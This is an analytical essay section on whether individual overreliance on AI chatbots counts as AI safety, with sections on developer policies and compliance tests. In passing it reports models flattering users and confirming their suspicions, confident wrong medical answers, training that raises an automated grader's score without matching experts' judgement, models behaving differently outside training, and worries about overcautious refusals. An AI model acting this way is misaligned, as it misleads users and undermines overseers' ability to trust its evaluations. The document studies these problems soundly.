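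## Arguments against treating individual overreliance as AI safety

Someone can accept that overreliance hurts people and still think AI safety researchers shouldn't work on it. They might say that catastrophes deserve the field's limited resources, that adults may rely on whatever they like, that other professions already deal with the problem, or that better AI will solve it. Few critics have written about overreliance itself. Most were discussing biased algorithms or explicit content, so all four arguments are reconstructions that apply their reasoning to overreliance.

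### The argument from priority

1. The money, researchers and political attention available for AI safety are limited.
2. Preventing catastrophes matters more than preventing the harm that overreliance does to individuals.
3. If AI safety includes individual overreliance, less will go to preventing catastrophes.
4. So AI safety should not include individual overreliance.

The second premise comes from the catastrophic conception of AI safety, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini collect several statements of that view. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), for example, describe the AI safety problem as the possibility that advanced systems threaten humanity's survival or permanently disempower it. By that standard, the case of the man with the blood-pressure tablets is a very low priority. The experts in the Delphi study also ranked overreliance 20th of 24 risks by severity.

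In *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, Albergotti (2024) reports the view of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about AI for more than a decade, that preventing extinction and making bank loans fair are different problems and need different names. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, would rather people named their specific concern, such as deepfakes. Albergotti also worries that if the people trying to stop terrorists from making bioweapons must also decide how chatbots portray ethnic diversity, bitter political disputes will make them less likely to succeed.

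That worry is weaker for overreliance than for bias, because voters of every party have children who use chatbots. Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Albergotti that issues such as young people's mental health have some bipartisan support.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on catastrophes would lose only its automatic priority in a broader field. A field that ranks projects by merit would still put this work first if it prevents more harm than other work, and if it doesn't, the narrower field was misspending its money. They suspect that it doesn't, but they give no estimate.

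The reply works for a field that ranks projects by merit, but funders and politicians may respond to labels instead. Harding and Kirk-Giannini can't easily dismiss this possibility, because their own case for the broad definition assumes that a field's boundaries affect who gets money and whom governments consult. If so, a broad definition could leave useful research on bioweapons short of funding, just as a narrow one could for research on chatbots.

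Whether broadening AI safety would reduce work on catastrophes depends partly on whether a broader field attracts more money. Suppose funders spend £10 million a year on AI safety, 80% of it on catastrophes, and broadening the field cuts that share to 60%. If the budget stayed the same, spending on catastrophes would fall from £8 million to £6 million. If new supporters raised the budget to £14 million, it would rise to £8.4 million. Neither Harding and Kirk-Giannini nor the critics give figures showing which outcome is more likely.

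Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, feared that people annoyed by overcautious AI systems might turn against alignment research. Measures against overreliance could easily provoke that reaction, for instance if a chatbot required users to give their own answer first. Replying to him in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Stephen Casper argues that work on present-day harm would win the field allies and teach it useful lessons. He thinks the field makes more enemies by dismissing such harm, but his evidence is mainly his own conversations.

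Britain's AI Safety Institute is a partial test of whether a broad label draws attention away from catastrophes. When Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, set it up in 2023, he said it would explore everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks, according to The Independent. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, told Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had always had, such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, also insisted that it had focused on security from the start, according to Fortune (2025).

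If Kyle and Hogarth are right, the broad label did not distract the institute from severe risks, which counts against the third premise. But both had a reason to play down the change, and The Independent reports that the institute's remit included AI's wider effects on society before it was renamed.

Using two names might satisfy both sides. A contributor to the online discussion *The goal of alignment is that the AI does not kill everyone* suggests "AI safety" for reducing negative effects of any kind and "AI existential safety" for preventing existential catastrophes. Donors could then see what they were paying for. Part of the present confusion comes from people who worried about extinction and, according to the researcher Andrew Critch, used "AI safety" as a euphemism for preventing it (quoted in *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, 2020). Harding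 and Kirk-Giannini would still object if the two names led to separate disciplines, because they think research on everyday harm can produce ideas for preventing catastrophes.

The argument from priority is more useful for deciding what to fund than for defining AI safety. It is a good reason for funders to spend more on preventing catastrophes than on preventing bad advice about cold remedies, but not a reason to neglect overreliance among people who check dangerous systems.

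### The argument from choice

1. Adults may decide for themselves whose advice to follow, even if they decide badly.
2. Someone who relies too much on a chatbot has made such a decision and bears most of the cost.
3. Stopping them for their own good is paternalism, which is wrong.
4. So AI safety researchers should not try to prevent individual overreliance.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, comes close to endorsing the first premise. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025) gives the company's internal motto as "Treat our adult users like adults" and says it wants to extend freedom as far as it can without causing harm. A month later, he defended the decision to allow erotica on ChatGPT by saying that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" (Fortune, 2025). He was not talking about people who follow bad advice, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in giving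 customers what they ask for.

Most remedies for overreliance leave people free to do what they choose. If the chatbot had linked to the leaflet, the man could still have taken the tablets. He wanted to know whether the combination was safe, and a correct warning would have told him. Developers can't avoid influencing people's choices, because they have to train a model to answer in some way, and a model that flatters people influences them too. Making users commit to an answer before they see the chatbot's is closer to paternalism, at least if they can't turn the feature off.

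The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises. Climbers are free to risk their lives, but rope makers still test their ropes, and a climber who accepts the risk of falling has not agreed to use a faulty rope. The argument supports limits on what researchers and developers may do about overreliance, but it doesn't show that they should ignore it. How strict those limits are depends on the user.

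An informed adult's heavy reliance on AI can be a personal choice rather than a safety concern. Suppose a retired engineer lets her chatbot choose her meals, her holidays and most of her books, knowing that it makes mistakes. Her friends may disapprove, but she understands what she is doing, can stop when she likes and harms nobody.

*From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a paper on AI companions, counts emotional reliance as overreliance when it becomes, for example, compulsive, exclusive or damaging to the person's autonomy. It avoids a threshold based only on how heavily people use a chatbot, because someone would then have to decide how much emotional support from AI is too much. The engineer's reliance is heavy but has none of the qualities in this definition, so it would not count as overreliance. If she were a doctor and let the chatbot choose her patients' medicines, however, the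 second premise would fail, because any harm would fall on her patients.

The first premise applies only to adults. Parents and schools make many of a 12-year-old's decisions because nobody expects him to weigh free evenings now against what he won't be able to do at 18. Altman accepts a version of this for teenagers, putting their safety ahead of privacy and freedom. OpenAI is building a system to estimate users' ages, and he says it will treat anyone whose age is in doubt as under 18. But the special rules he describes concern flirtation, suicide and self-harm, so they wouldn't stop a child from having ChatGPT write all his homework.

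Suppose a man in a manic episode asks a chatbot to help him give away his savings tonight. He is an adult and the money is his, but a month earlier he would probably have said he'd want to be slowed down. Waiting until morning does him little harm if he is well and may save him from ruin if he isn't. But a chatbot that sees only his messages can't easily tell mania from generosity, which favours mild steps, such as suggesting that he sleep on it and ring his sister, over refusing to help.

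Suppose that for two years a woman has asked a chatbot how to answer every message from her friends. She no longer feels able to reply without it, and says she is happy with the arrangement. She seems to be an informed adult, but her reliance has weakened the judgement she would need to assess the arrangement, because she has stopped exercising it.

There is a little evidence that people start to wait for AI help, but it doesn't show that anyone's judgement got worse. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) examined an assistant that offers help without being asked. Several participants described waiting for it to help, and some were frustrated when it didn't. The researchers suggest that users may begin to defer judgement or delay action in the hope of getting help. But people also wait for a colleague who usually knows the answer.

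Ignoring the woman's consent would be dangerous, because anyone who dislikes another person's choice can claim that the person's judgement is impaired. It would be better to help her find out whether she can still write to her friends on her own. The chatbot could ask how she would reply before it offers a draft, with an option to turn this off, or she could try a few weeks without it. If she can write to them herself and still prefers the chatbot's drafts, the decision is hers. If she wants to stop but can't, she is no longer simply exercising a choice, and the argument gives little reason to withhold help.

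### The argument from division of labour

1. Human factors research, consumer protection, medicine and education already deal with harm from overreliance.
2. When other fields already deal with a kind of harm, AI safety should leave it to them.
3. So AI safety should leave individual overreliance to them.

Albergotti makes a general case for the second premise by comparing AI safety to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the American agency that protects workers from injury. He asks readers to imagine that the agency also had to prevent discrimination, retrain people who lose their jobs and cut carbon emissions. He argues that no agency or profession can deal with every effect of AI. Kyle reasoned similarly when he told Parliament that other parts of his department handle bias.

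Human factors research, which studies how people work with machines, supports the first premise well. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises some of the field's findings on automation bias. Researchers distinguish errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. A systematic review of decision aids in medicine found that wrong advice leads to errors of commission, and that how an aid presents its advice and how much effort people put into checking it both contribute. Hospitals can work on both factors without help from AI safety researchers. Similarly, schools can hold supervised exams, and consumer regulators can act against companies that exaggerate what their chatbots can do.

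But each of these institutions controls only part of the problem. The man with the tablets asked his question at home, where no doctor or pharmacist saw it. A hospital can redesign its own decision aid, but it can't change the chatbot its patients use. Only the developer can change how a model behaves across homes, schools and hospitals. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore call on AI researchers to build systems that express doubt in proportion to their chance of being wrong and that slow users down at critical decisions.

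Developers can't solve everything either. In *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay on AI Snake Oil, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that safety depends largely on where and how people use a model. A model doesn't have the information to distinguish homework questions from others, so it can't refuse only the requests that help pupils cheat. Narayanan and Kapoor leave overreliance on legal and medical advice out of their argument and call its place in AI safety "debatable", but they agree that it makes sense to study models to understand it. Schools therefore have to do much of the work of preventing cheating on homework, while developers can do more about false answers on medicines.

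*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of safety. Downstream safety concerns a system in its context of use, such as a self-driving car on particular roads. Upstream safety concerns a model apart from any specific application, such as whether it can evade human control. Overreliance has upstream causes, such as a model's tendency to sound certain, and downstream causes, such as a doctor having only two minutes to check the model's answer.

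Even where a remedy exists, companies may not use it. One expert surveyed by Saeri and colleagues wrote that organisations deploying AI have reasons not to adopt existing methods of reducing overreliance, and that they will be responsible if they don't. More research from any field would not fix that, but a regulator might.

The reply shows that other fields need developers' help, but not that this help has to count as AI safety work. A company's designers or medical advisers could provide it.

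### The argument from progress

1. Overreliance means relying on an AI system beyond what its abilities warrant.
2. As AI systems become more accurate, their abilities will warrant more reliance.
3. So overreliance will shrink as AI improves.
4. AI safety should not spend scarce effort on a problem that will solve itself.

In *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), the philosopher Benjamin Lange sets out an argument that would support the second premise, although he does not discuss what belongs to AI safety. On this argument, you will be right more often if you adopt the answers of a reliably more accurate source than if you weigh them against your own reasoning. Lange calls the resulting view AI preemptionism, because the system's answer replaces the user's own reasons.

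Lange rejects this view. A system with an excellent record may seem infallible, so people may assume that it has already considered facts that only they know. Many systems also give no reasons that a user can examine, and a doctor who stops thinking about a case has nothing left with which to question the answer. He proposes that people defer by default to a system of proven reliability, but reconsider if

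- the question lies outside the area in which the system has proved reliable,
- there is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors,
- a comparably reliable expert or AI system disagrees, or
- they have information that the system plausibly did not consider.

This is sensible advice, but noticing these exceptions takes skill and attention, and both may decline when the system is nearly always right. Lange hopes that having to look for exceptions will keep experts in practice, but that seems optimistic if they find one only every few months.

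More accurate AI can even leave people with more uncaught errors. The figures in this example are assumed, not measured.

| | Older system | Better system |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 100 | 1,000 |
| Error rate | 10% | 1% |
| Errors | 10 | 10 |
| Share of errors that people miss | 50% | 90% |
| Uncaught errors | 5 | 9 |

The number of uncaught errors is the number of uses times the error rate times the share of errors that people miss. The better system makes a tenth as many errors per use, but people use it ten times as often, so the total number of errors stays the same. Because people also check less carefully, they miss nine errors instead of five. To keep the number at five, developers would have to cut the error rate to about 0.56%, one eighteenth of the original rate.

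Research on other tasks supports the assumption that people miss more errors when errors are rare. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people who labelled images missed a larger share of targets when targets were rarer. In one experiment, they missed more than half when 10% of images contained a target. Combining several people's labels usually reduced errors, but it increased the misses in that case because most people were making the same mistake. The participants were not checking AI answers, so the size of the effect may differ for chatbots.

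Research on automation supports the same conclusion. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) notes that people tend to become less aware as automation becomes more robust. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes a related problem, which researchers call the irony of automation. The more capable a system is, the harder it is for a person to step in reliably, because they get less practice and the cases that require intervention are rare and difficult.

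The example does not show that better AI is bad for people. The better system also gives 990 right answers instead of 90, and the chance that any one use ends in an uncaught error falls from 5% to 0.9%. Someone who follows it without checking may be acting reasonably, and if so, the nine errors are not overreliance under the capability definition. They would still do harm, and could do much more than the five if people had begun to trust the system with more important decisions.

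The objection holds when accuracy improves faster than use and inattention grow. It also holds for someone who could never have caught the errors. If the man with the tablets believes everything the chatbot tells him about medicines, he can't become any less careful, so halving its error rate halves his risk each time he asks. The objection also holds when errors are easy to undo, such as a bad restaurant recommendation.

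Imperfect AI can also improve safety when it acts as a second check, as *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues. Suppose a nurse misses 10% of dosing errors and an AI system independently misses 20%. Together they miss 2% (0.1 × 0.2). But if the nurse becomes less careful because of the system and starts to miss half of the errors, together they miss 10%, and patients are no safer than with the nurse alone.

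The harm from some kinds of overreliance does not depend on the AI system's accuracy. A student who has a chatbot do her maths may learn no more from perfect answers than from flawed ones. Someone may give up friends for a companion chatbot sooner if it becomes a better companion.

### A duty of developers without being AI safety

Someone can accept these objections and still think that overreliance is a real harm and that developers have a duty to reduce it, but as work separate from AI safety. Banking has a similar division between consumer protection, which includes the duty not to mislead customers about fees, and financial stability, which includes the duty not to take risks that could bring down the financial system. Both duties are serious, but different officials often enforce them.

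Some companies already accept responsibility for overreliance in documents about their products or their ethics. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, quotes a note on the Copilot assistant in which Microsoft warns that overreliance could lead to financial, psychological or physical harm. It also quotes the software company SAP's policy that AI systems should not encourage users' affection. A company can follow such policies whether or not it considers them part of AI safety.

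The middle position is attractive in the cases of the man with the tablets and the student. But it should include an exception for people who check dangerous systems, because the argument from oversight still applies to them.

Calling overreliance AI safety could change who works on the problem and how that work is funded, but the man would still have needed a correct answer or an honest admission of doubt from the chatbot. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want researchers on everyday and catastrophic harm to publish in the same places, funders to support work that makes no claim to prevent catastrophes, and AI companies to stop separating their "ethics" and "safety" teams. A government that counted overreliance as AI safety might also ask its AI safety institute to test for it.

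Labeling overreliance a safety issue might matter most just before a release. If a developer finds that its new model agrees with users' mistakes more often than the old one did, a product team may weigh the harm against how much customers like the model, while a safety team with the power to delay the release may hold it back. A company could give its product team the same power, and then the label would matter much less.

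## How developers and public bodies classify overreliance, and what they ask of AI models

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company's Preparedness Framework deals with risks from the most advanced capabilities, while its Model Spec sets out how its models should behave in general. Overreliance comes under the Model Spec. Anthropic divides its documents in much the same way. This classification doesn't mean that either company treats overreliance as minor, and OpenAI gives its main rule on emotional reliance the same authority as its rule against helping people make chemical weapons.

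### Frameworks for severe risks

In the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk from it is

- plausible, meaning that someone can trace a path from the capability to severe harm,
- measurable, meaning that tests of the model can closely track the potential for that harm,
- severe, meaning death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage,
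- net new, meaning that nobody could have done the same with the tools of 2021, and
- instantaneous or irremediable, meaning that people feel the harm at once or have no feasible way to put it right.

The capabilities that OpenAI tracks on this basis concern biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself.

Most overreliance fails the last test. Small losses from bad advice could add up to hundreds of billions of dollars, but slowly, and people could correct many of them along the way. Gradual disempowerment is harder to rule out, because that test also covers slow harm that nobody can reverse. It would probably fail on measurement instead, because OpenAI can test whether a model is able to help with a cyberattack but can't learn from testing the model alone how dependent a society will become on it.

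The same version of the framework dropped persuasion from the tracked categories. OpenAI said it would handle that risk through the Model Spec and its rules for customers, so removing a topic from the framework does not necessarily mean the company has stopped addressing it.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company rewrote in February 2026, also addresses catastrophic risks, such as AI that helps people make biological weapons or that automates AI research. It does not count overreliance by ordinary users among them. But the argument from oversight applies to Anthropic's own staff, because the policy depends on them to judge whether a model is dangerous. If they accept an AI system's analysis too readily, the safeguards become weaker.

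Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework comes closest to covering overreliance. In September 2025 the company added harmful manipulation to the framework, defined as a model's capacity to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, to a degree that could cause severe harm if someone misused it. Reliance without manipulation is not included. The category could apply to a chatbot that talks thousands of voters out of voting, but it would not apply to one that gives a thousand people the same wrong answer about cold remedies, because that chatbot has no special power to persuade and the people just didn't check its answer.

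### The Model Spec

In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) sorts risks into misaligned goals, harmful instructions and execution errors. It gives a wrong dose of medicine as an example of an execution error. The false answer about the blood-pressure tablets would therefore count as a mistake by the model rather than a failing of the man who believed it. OpenAI's remedies are to avoid such errors, express uncertainty and give people the information to decide for themselves.

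Each rule has a level of authority, which determines who can switch it off. Three of the rules bear directly on reliance.

| Rule | Level | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Respect real-world ties | Root | No developer or user |
| Don't be sycophantic | User | Developers and users, if they say so explicitly |
| Express uncertainty | Guideline | Developers and users, even by implication |

The first rule forbids a model to take part in any relationship that undermines a user's capacity or desire for relationships with people. If a user is considering giving up on his friends, the model may sympathise and ask whether he has told them how he feels. It may not agree that people are a disappointment and offer itself instead. The rule also covers some delegated decisions. When a user asks whether to break up with her boyfriend, OpenAI wants the model to help her work out when her feelings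 changed, and counts the answer "Honestly? Yes" as a violation.

OpenAI says it reserves the root level for rules that it thinks nearly everyone needs. Most of them concern catastrophe, physical harm, the law or the chain of command, so the rule on emotional reliance is unusual. The other two rules, against flattery and unwarranted confidence, are much easier to switch off, although both behaviors are among the more likely causes of overreliance.

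It is reasonable to let users change this default, since someone who asks a chatbot to praise her poem knows why it is praising her. The case is weaker for developers, the companies that build products on OpenAI's models, because they can change a default without their customers knowing. OpenAI acknowledges this problem where a developer has told a model to argue one side of a political question. A company that sells an encouraging "life coach" could create the same problem with flattery.

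OpenAI's rule on uncertainty sensibly asks a model to express doubt whenever the doubt would or should affect what the user does. OpenAI also ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

That order doesn't settle when to hedge, because it leaves out how much worse each outcome is than the one before. Suppose an unnecessary hedge costs the user 1 unit of trouble, and a confident mistake costs her 20 units more than a hedged one. If p is the chance that the answer is wrong, the model should hedge when

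20 × p > 1 × (1 − p), or p > 1/21 ≈ 5%

For a restaurant recommendation, the extra harm might be only 2 units, and the model should then hedge only when p is above about 33%. A single threshold for all subjects would therefore make the model hedge too much on restaurant questions or dangerously little on medical ones.

OpenAI has since changed the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), it added principles for users aged 13 to 17 in December 2025, under which models should encourage teenagers at risk to involve parents or other trusted adults. On 18 August 2026 it clarified what relationships a model may have with teenagers and how it should handle false or unsupported premises. It also added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The last two changes could help with ordinary wrong answers, since people catch more of an AI's errors when they know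 where it tends to fail.

Other updates affect reliance even though they aren't about it. In March 2026, OpenAI reduced the number of caveats in one model's answers. This is an improvement only if the removed caveats contained no useful information, and OpenAI describes them as unnecessary. Two weeks later, it cut down on teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe…", which should make it easier to stop talking to the chatbot.

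### Claude's constitution

In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which describes the character and conduct it wants the model to have. The constitution discusses reliance explicitly, mainly as part of being helpful. It says Claude should not flatter people or encourage them to rely on it when this isn't in their real interest. Anthropic accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection.

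Under this test, someone can rely too much on a chatbot that is always right, which the outcome and capability definitions rule out. The test therefore fits cases of emotional reliance and lost skills better than they do. Its weakness is that Claude has to guess, often from a few lines of text, what a stranger would think after reflection.

In its discussion of people's ability to think for themselves, Anthropic also accepts that people may depend on sources they can't check, such as a good doctor or an encyclopedia, if the source is reliable and their trust responds to its reliability. Hardwig set much the same condition for deferring to experts.

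In Anthropic's constitution for Claude, being "broadly safe" chiefly means not undermining people's ability to oversee and correct AI. Anthropic puts reliance under helpfulness and ethics instead, and doesn't include it in the short list of things Claude must never do. Anthropic and OpenAI both treat overreliance as a matter of how a model should behave, but OpenAI has made one part of it an absolute rule, while Anthropic leaves nearly all of it to Claude's judgement.

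### Laws and official guidance

Public bodies don't agree on a heading either.

| Document | What it names | Heading | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Automation bias | Human oversight | A legal duty on providers of high-risk systems |
| NIST's generative AI profile (2024) | Automation bias, overreliance, emotional entanglement | Human-AI configuration | Voluntary advice |
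| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Reliance on AI and automation bias | Risks to human autonomy | A summary of evidence for governments |
| China's 2026 rules on human-like AI services | Emotional dependence and addiction | Human-like interaction | Duties on the companies that provide them |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output. Awareness alone would achieve little if it works like the general warnings that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed. But the article also requires that overseers be able to interpret the output, disregard it and stop the system, so they can act on their doubts.

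"High-risk" refers to particular uses, such as sorting job applications or marking exams. The article is therefore more about oversight than individual overreliance. It protects a job applicant from a recruiter's overreliance, but it generally does not protect someone who asks a chatbot about cold remedies at home.

A profile from NIST, the American standards agency, lists 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. One of them, human-AI configuration, includes both relying on AI too much and avoiding it for no good reason. A company that followed the profile would have to look for both problems, but the profile is voluntary.

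The International AI Safety Report, written by a large group of independent experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, classes threats to human autonomy as systemic risks, alongside effects on jobs. Because the report is official, its coverage of overreliance is some evidence that governments now use the term "AI safety" to include the problem, though not that they should.

China has gone furthest on emotional reliance. In a December 2025 draft, its internet regulator proposed banning companies from designing human-like services to replace social contact or make users addicted. Companies would also have had to assess how dependent users were and remind them when they had used a service for two hours without a break. Such rules cover patterns of use that a rule about single answers would miss. The drawback is that a company can't assess someone's dependence without analysing very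 private conversations.

### The MIT repository and what companies disclose

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,725 risks from 74 existing documents and sorts them into seven domains. "Overreliance and unsafe use" is category 5.1, in the domain of human-computer interaction, next to the loss of human agency. Misalignment and dangerous capabilities are in another domain, whose title includes "AI system safety". This separation is weak evidence that overreliance falls outside AI safety, because the domains group risks by their effects and were not meant to decide which field should study each one.

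The overreliance category is also broad. It includes material and emotional dependence, inappropriate relationships with AI, criminals who exploit people's trust, and harm from using AI in a medical emergency. The Delphi study used the same 24 categories, so its experts had to give all of these a single severity rating. We therefore can't infer from the category's rank of 20th how severe any one of them is.

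Some of the same researchers then examined 539 public documents from 200 large companies to see what they said about the 24 risks. Their paper, *Unmitigated?*, dated October 2026, counted a risk as acknowledged if a company recognised that it existed, whether or not the company described a response.

| Risk | Share of the 100 largest companies that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% |
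| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% |
| False information | 16% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 6% |
| Loss of human agency | 4% |
| AI misalignment | 2% |

The estimate for overreliance among the largest 1,000 companies is 1.5%, but it is based on very few cases. The researchers included all of the top 100 and a random sample of 100 from the other 900, so each company in the sample counts as nine. They found six cases in the top 100 and one in the sample, so the estimate is (6 + 9) / 1,000, or 1.5%. One more case in the sample would have raised it to 2.4%.

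Even fewer companies acknowledged misalignment than overreliance, so these low figures don't show that businesses consider overreliance trivial. Across all 24 risks, *Unmitigated?* found no correlation between how severe experts thought a risk was and how many companies acknowledged it. A company may also address a risk without publishing anything about it, or mention it and do nothing. The researchers sampled publicly traded companies, so the figures leave out several developers of the most capable models, whose rules matter most here.

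### A programmer who wants code and no lesson

Suppose a programmer asks for a script that renames 5,000 files and says she doesn't want an explanation. Anthropic and OpenAI would both have the model give her the script. Anthropic uses a nearly identical case as an example of acceptable reliance, because someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it. OpenAI uses the choice between explaining code and just delivering it to show why models need defaults, which users can change.

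That seems right, because her time and skills are her own, even if she may learn less, as the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's trial did when they had the assistant write everything. The answer would change if she had said she was preparing for a job interview where she would have to write such scripts herself, because Anthropic makes an exception for people who have said they want to improve their abilities.

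Even though she asked for no lesson, she still needs to know before she runs the script if it would overwrite two files that have the same name. A one-sentence warning is enough, and it helps her check the work without teaching her anything she didn't ask about. The warning matters more if the files belong to other people, because her choice to go without it would put them at risk too.

### A student who asks for a finished essay

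A student might ask a model for 1,000 words on whether cities should limit the height of buildings. OpenAI's Model Spec contains a similar request, for an argument that cities should allow no more than three storeys. OpenAI wants the model to write it and counts a refusal as a violation. The example is meant to show that models should argue any side of a question on request, and it doesn't address schoolwork. But a student, a councillor and a journalist may all send a model exactly the same words.

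Anthropic's test lets Claude respond differently when it can reasonably infer that dependence isn't in the person's interest. That inference is fairly safe if the student has pasted in an assignment sheet that tells pupils to develop their own argument, but without the sheet it is a guess. A model would lecture councillors if it assumed too often that the user was a student, and would write many school essays if it never assumed so.

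A good compromise with an adult would be for the model to ask once whether he wants a draft or help writing his own, and then do as he says. Answering would take a councillor a few seconds, and the question would give a student who hadn't thought about the difference a chance to do so, though a student who only wants to finish quickly will ask for the draft.

Teenagers' age might justify more protection against overreliance, but developers' special rules for them mostly address other dangers. OpenAI's list of areas where its models should take extra care with teenagers includes self-harm, romantic roleplay, explicit content, dangerous activities, eating disorders and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret, but not homework.

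Schools have more control, because under the Model Spec a developer's instructions outrank a user's. A school that builds its own tutor on an OpenAI model can instruct it to give hints and never write essays, and pupils should not be able to override that instruction. GPT Tutor in the Turkish experiment worked roughly this way, and the pupils who used it avoided the loss that GPT Base caused. But a pupil can still open an ordinary chatbot on his phone, so the school still needs supervised exams.

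### A lonely user who returns every night

OpenAI's Model Spec gives the example of a user who says she is feeling a little lonely tonight. OpenAI approves of a reply in which the model says it is sorry to hear that, offers to talk and asks what would help. It rejects one in which the model says that it wishes it could hold her and that talking to her makes it happy. Anthropic similarly wants Claude to give emotional support while showing that it cares whether the person has other support.

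Neither example covers a user who comes back for the fiftieth night. The approved reply would still be kind and contain nothing false, but the user might have spent those evenings talking to the model instead of phoning people. A model can respond to that pattern only if it has some record of the earlier conversations. OpenAI concedes that a model rarely knows a user's full situation, and it treats memory as a product feature that the Model Spec doesn't describe.

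Even if a model remembered every conversation, the number of visits would be a poor guide to overreliance. One woman might talk to a chatbot for ten minutes after each night shift, when everyone she knows is asleep, and see her friends at weekends. Another might visit just as often but have stopped answering her sister's messages. The model should pay attention to what the user is giving up. It could ask the second woman about her sister and perhaps offer to help her write back. It should be slower to push someone to use the chatbot less if she has lost all her human support, since withdrawing it would leave her with nobody.

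In *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2026) offer a way to score replies in such conversations. They label a reply as reinforcing companionship if it flatters the user, suggests that the AI is human, keeps the conversation going longer than necessary or presents AI as better than people. They label it as maintaining boundaries if, for instance, it recommends human support or declines a human role. One reply can have several labels.

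These labels would identify the worst replies to the lonely user, but they are less useful for deciding how often a model should recommend other people. If a model did so every night, its replies would keep getting a good label, even though the woman on the night shift would find them tiresome and the woman with nobody might feel dismissed. How a model should space such suggestions over many weeks is still an open question, and neither developer's rules cover it in any detail.

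### Whether models comply

*Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, an essay from inside OpenAI, promised more tests of behaviour that could affect users emotionally. In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests it runs on new models before release, alongside its existing tests on suicide and self-harm. This is the clearest case of a developer treating individual overreliance as a safety matter in practice, although OpenAI's framework for severe risks does not cover it.

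OpenAI published several results for the updated GPT-5 at the same time.

| Measure of emotional-reliance responses | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations | 97% followed OpenAI's rules, up from 50% for the previous GPT-5 |
| Estimate from real use of ChatGPT | About 80% fewer responses that broke the rules |
| Clinicians' ratings of 507 responses | 42% fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o |

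All three point to a real improvement, but they differ a lot in size. In the automated test, failures fell from 50% to 3%, a 94% reduction and more than twice the reduction clinicians found. Part of the gap may arise because clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the automated test compared it with an earlier GPT-5. Another likely reason is that OpenAI wrote the rules, trained the model to follow them and then had an automated grader apply them. Such training can improve a model's score with the grader without making the model equally good by clinicians' standards.

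The clinicians agreed with each other on 71% to 77% of responses across mental health, suicide and emotional reliance. They would have agreed on 50% if each had labeled half of the responses undesirable at random. So a score of 97% means that the model nearly always did what OpenAI wanted, on a subject where experts often disagree about what a good response is.

OpenAI's later system cards (the reports developers publish with new models) include a score for emotional reliance. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes scores for sycophancy and for encouraging users' delusions. These tests measure the models' replies, not whether anyone accepted a wrong answer, lost a skill or stopped seeing friends. Developers would need to study people to measure those effects.

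OpenAI doesn't claim that its models fully follow the rest of the Model Spec. It says it usually writes the document zero to three months ahead of what its models do. Training can also teach a model something the company didn't intend, and a model that behaves well in training may behave differently in situations training didn't cover. In March 2026 the company released a set of tests meant to cover as many of the Model Spec's statements as possible, with a few examples each. It reports that newer models do broadly better than older ones, but notes that a small part of the improvement comes from judging old models by rules written after their release.

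The best evidence on Claude's behavior predates its new constitution. Sharma and colleagues studied conversations from December 2025, in which Claude sometimes confirmed users' suspicions about other people and wrote whole messages for them to send. This is hard to reconcile with the constitution Anthropic published a month later. Such conversations were rare, and Anthropic could find out whether they have become rarer by running the same analysis on a week from late 2026.

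None of these results covers the programmer or the student. To test the programmer's case, researchers could hide a serious flaw in a task, ask for code without explanation and count how often the model mentions the flaw anyway. For the student's case, they could send pairs of requests that differ only in whether they show signs of schoolwork, to see whether the model detects the signs and whether it bothers councillors whose requests show none. The lonely user's case would take the most resources to test, because researchers would have to run conversations over many simulated evenings with the chatbot's memory switched on, and have the user mention her sister a little less each week.
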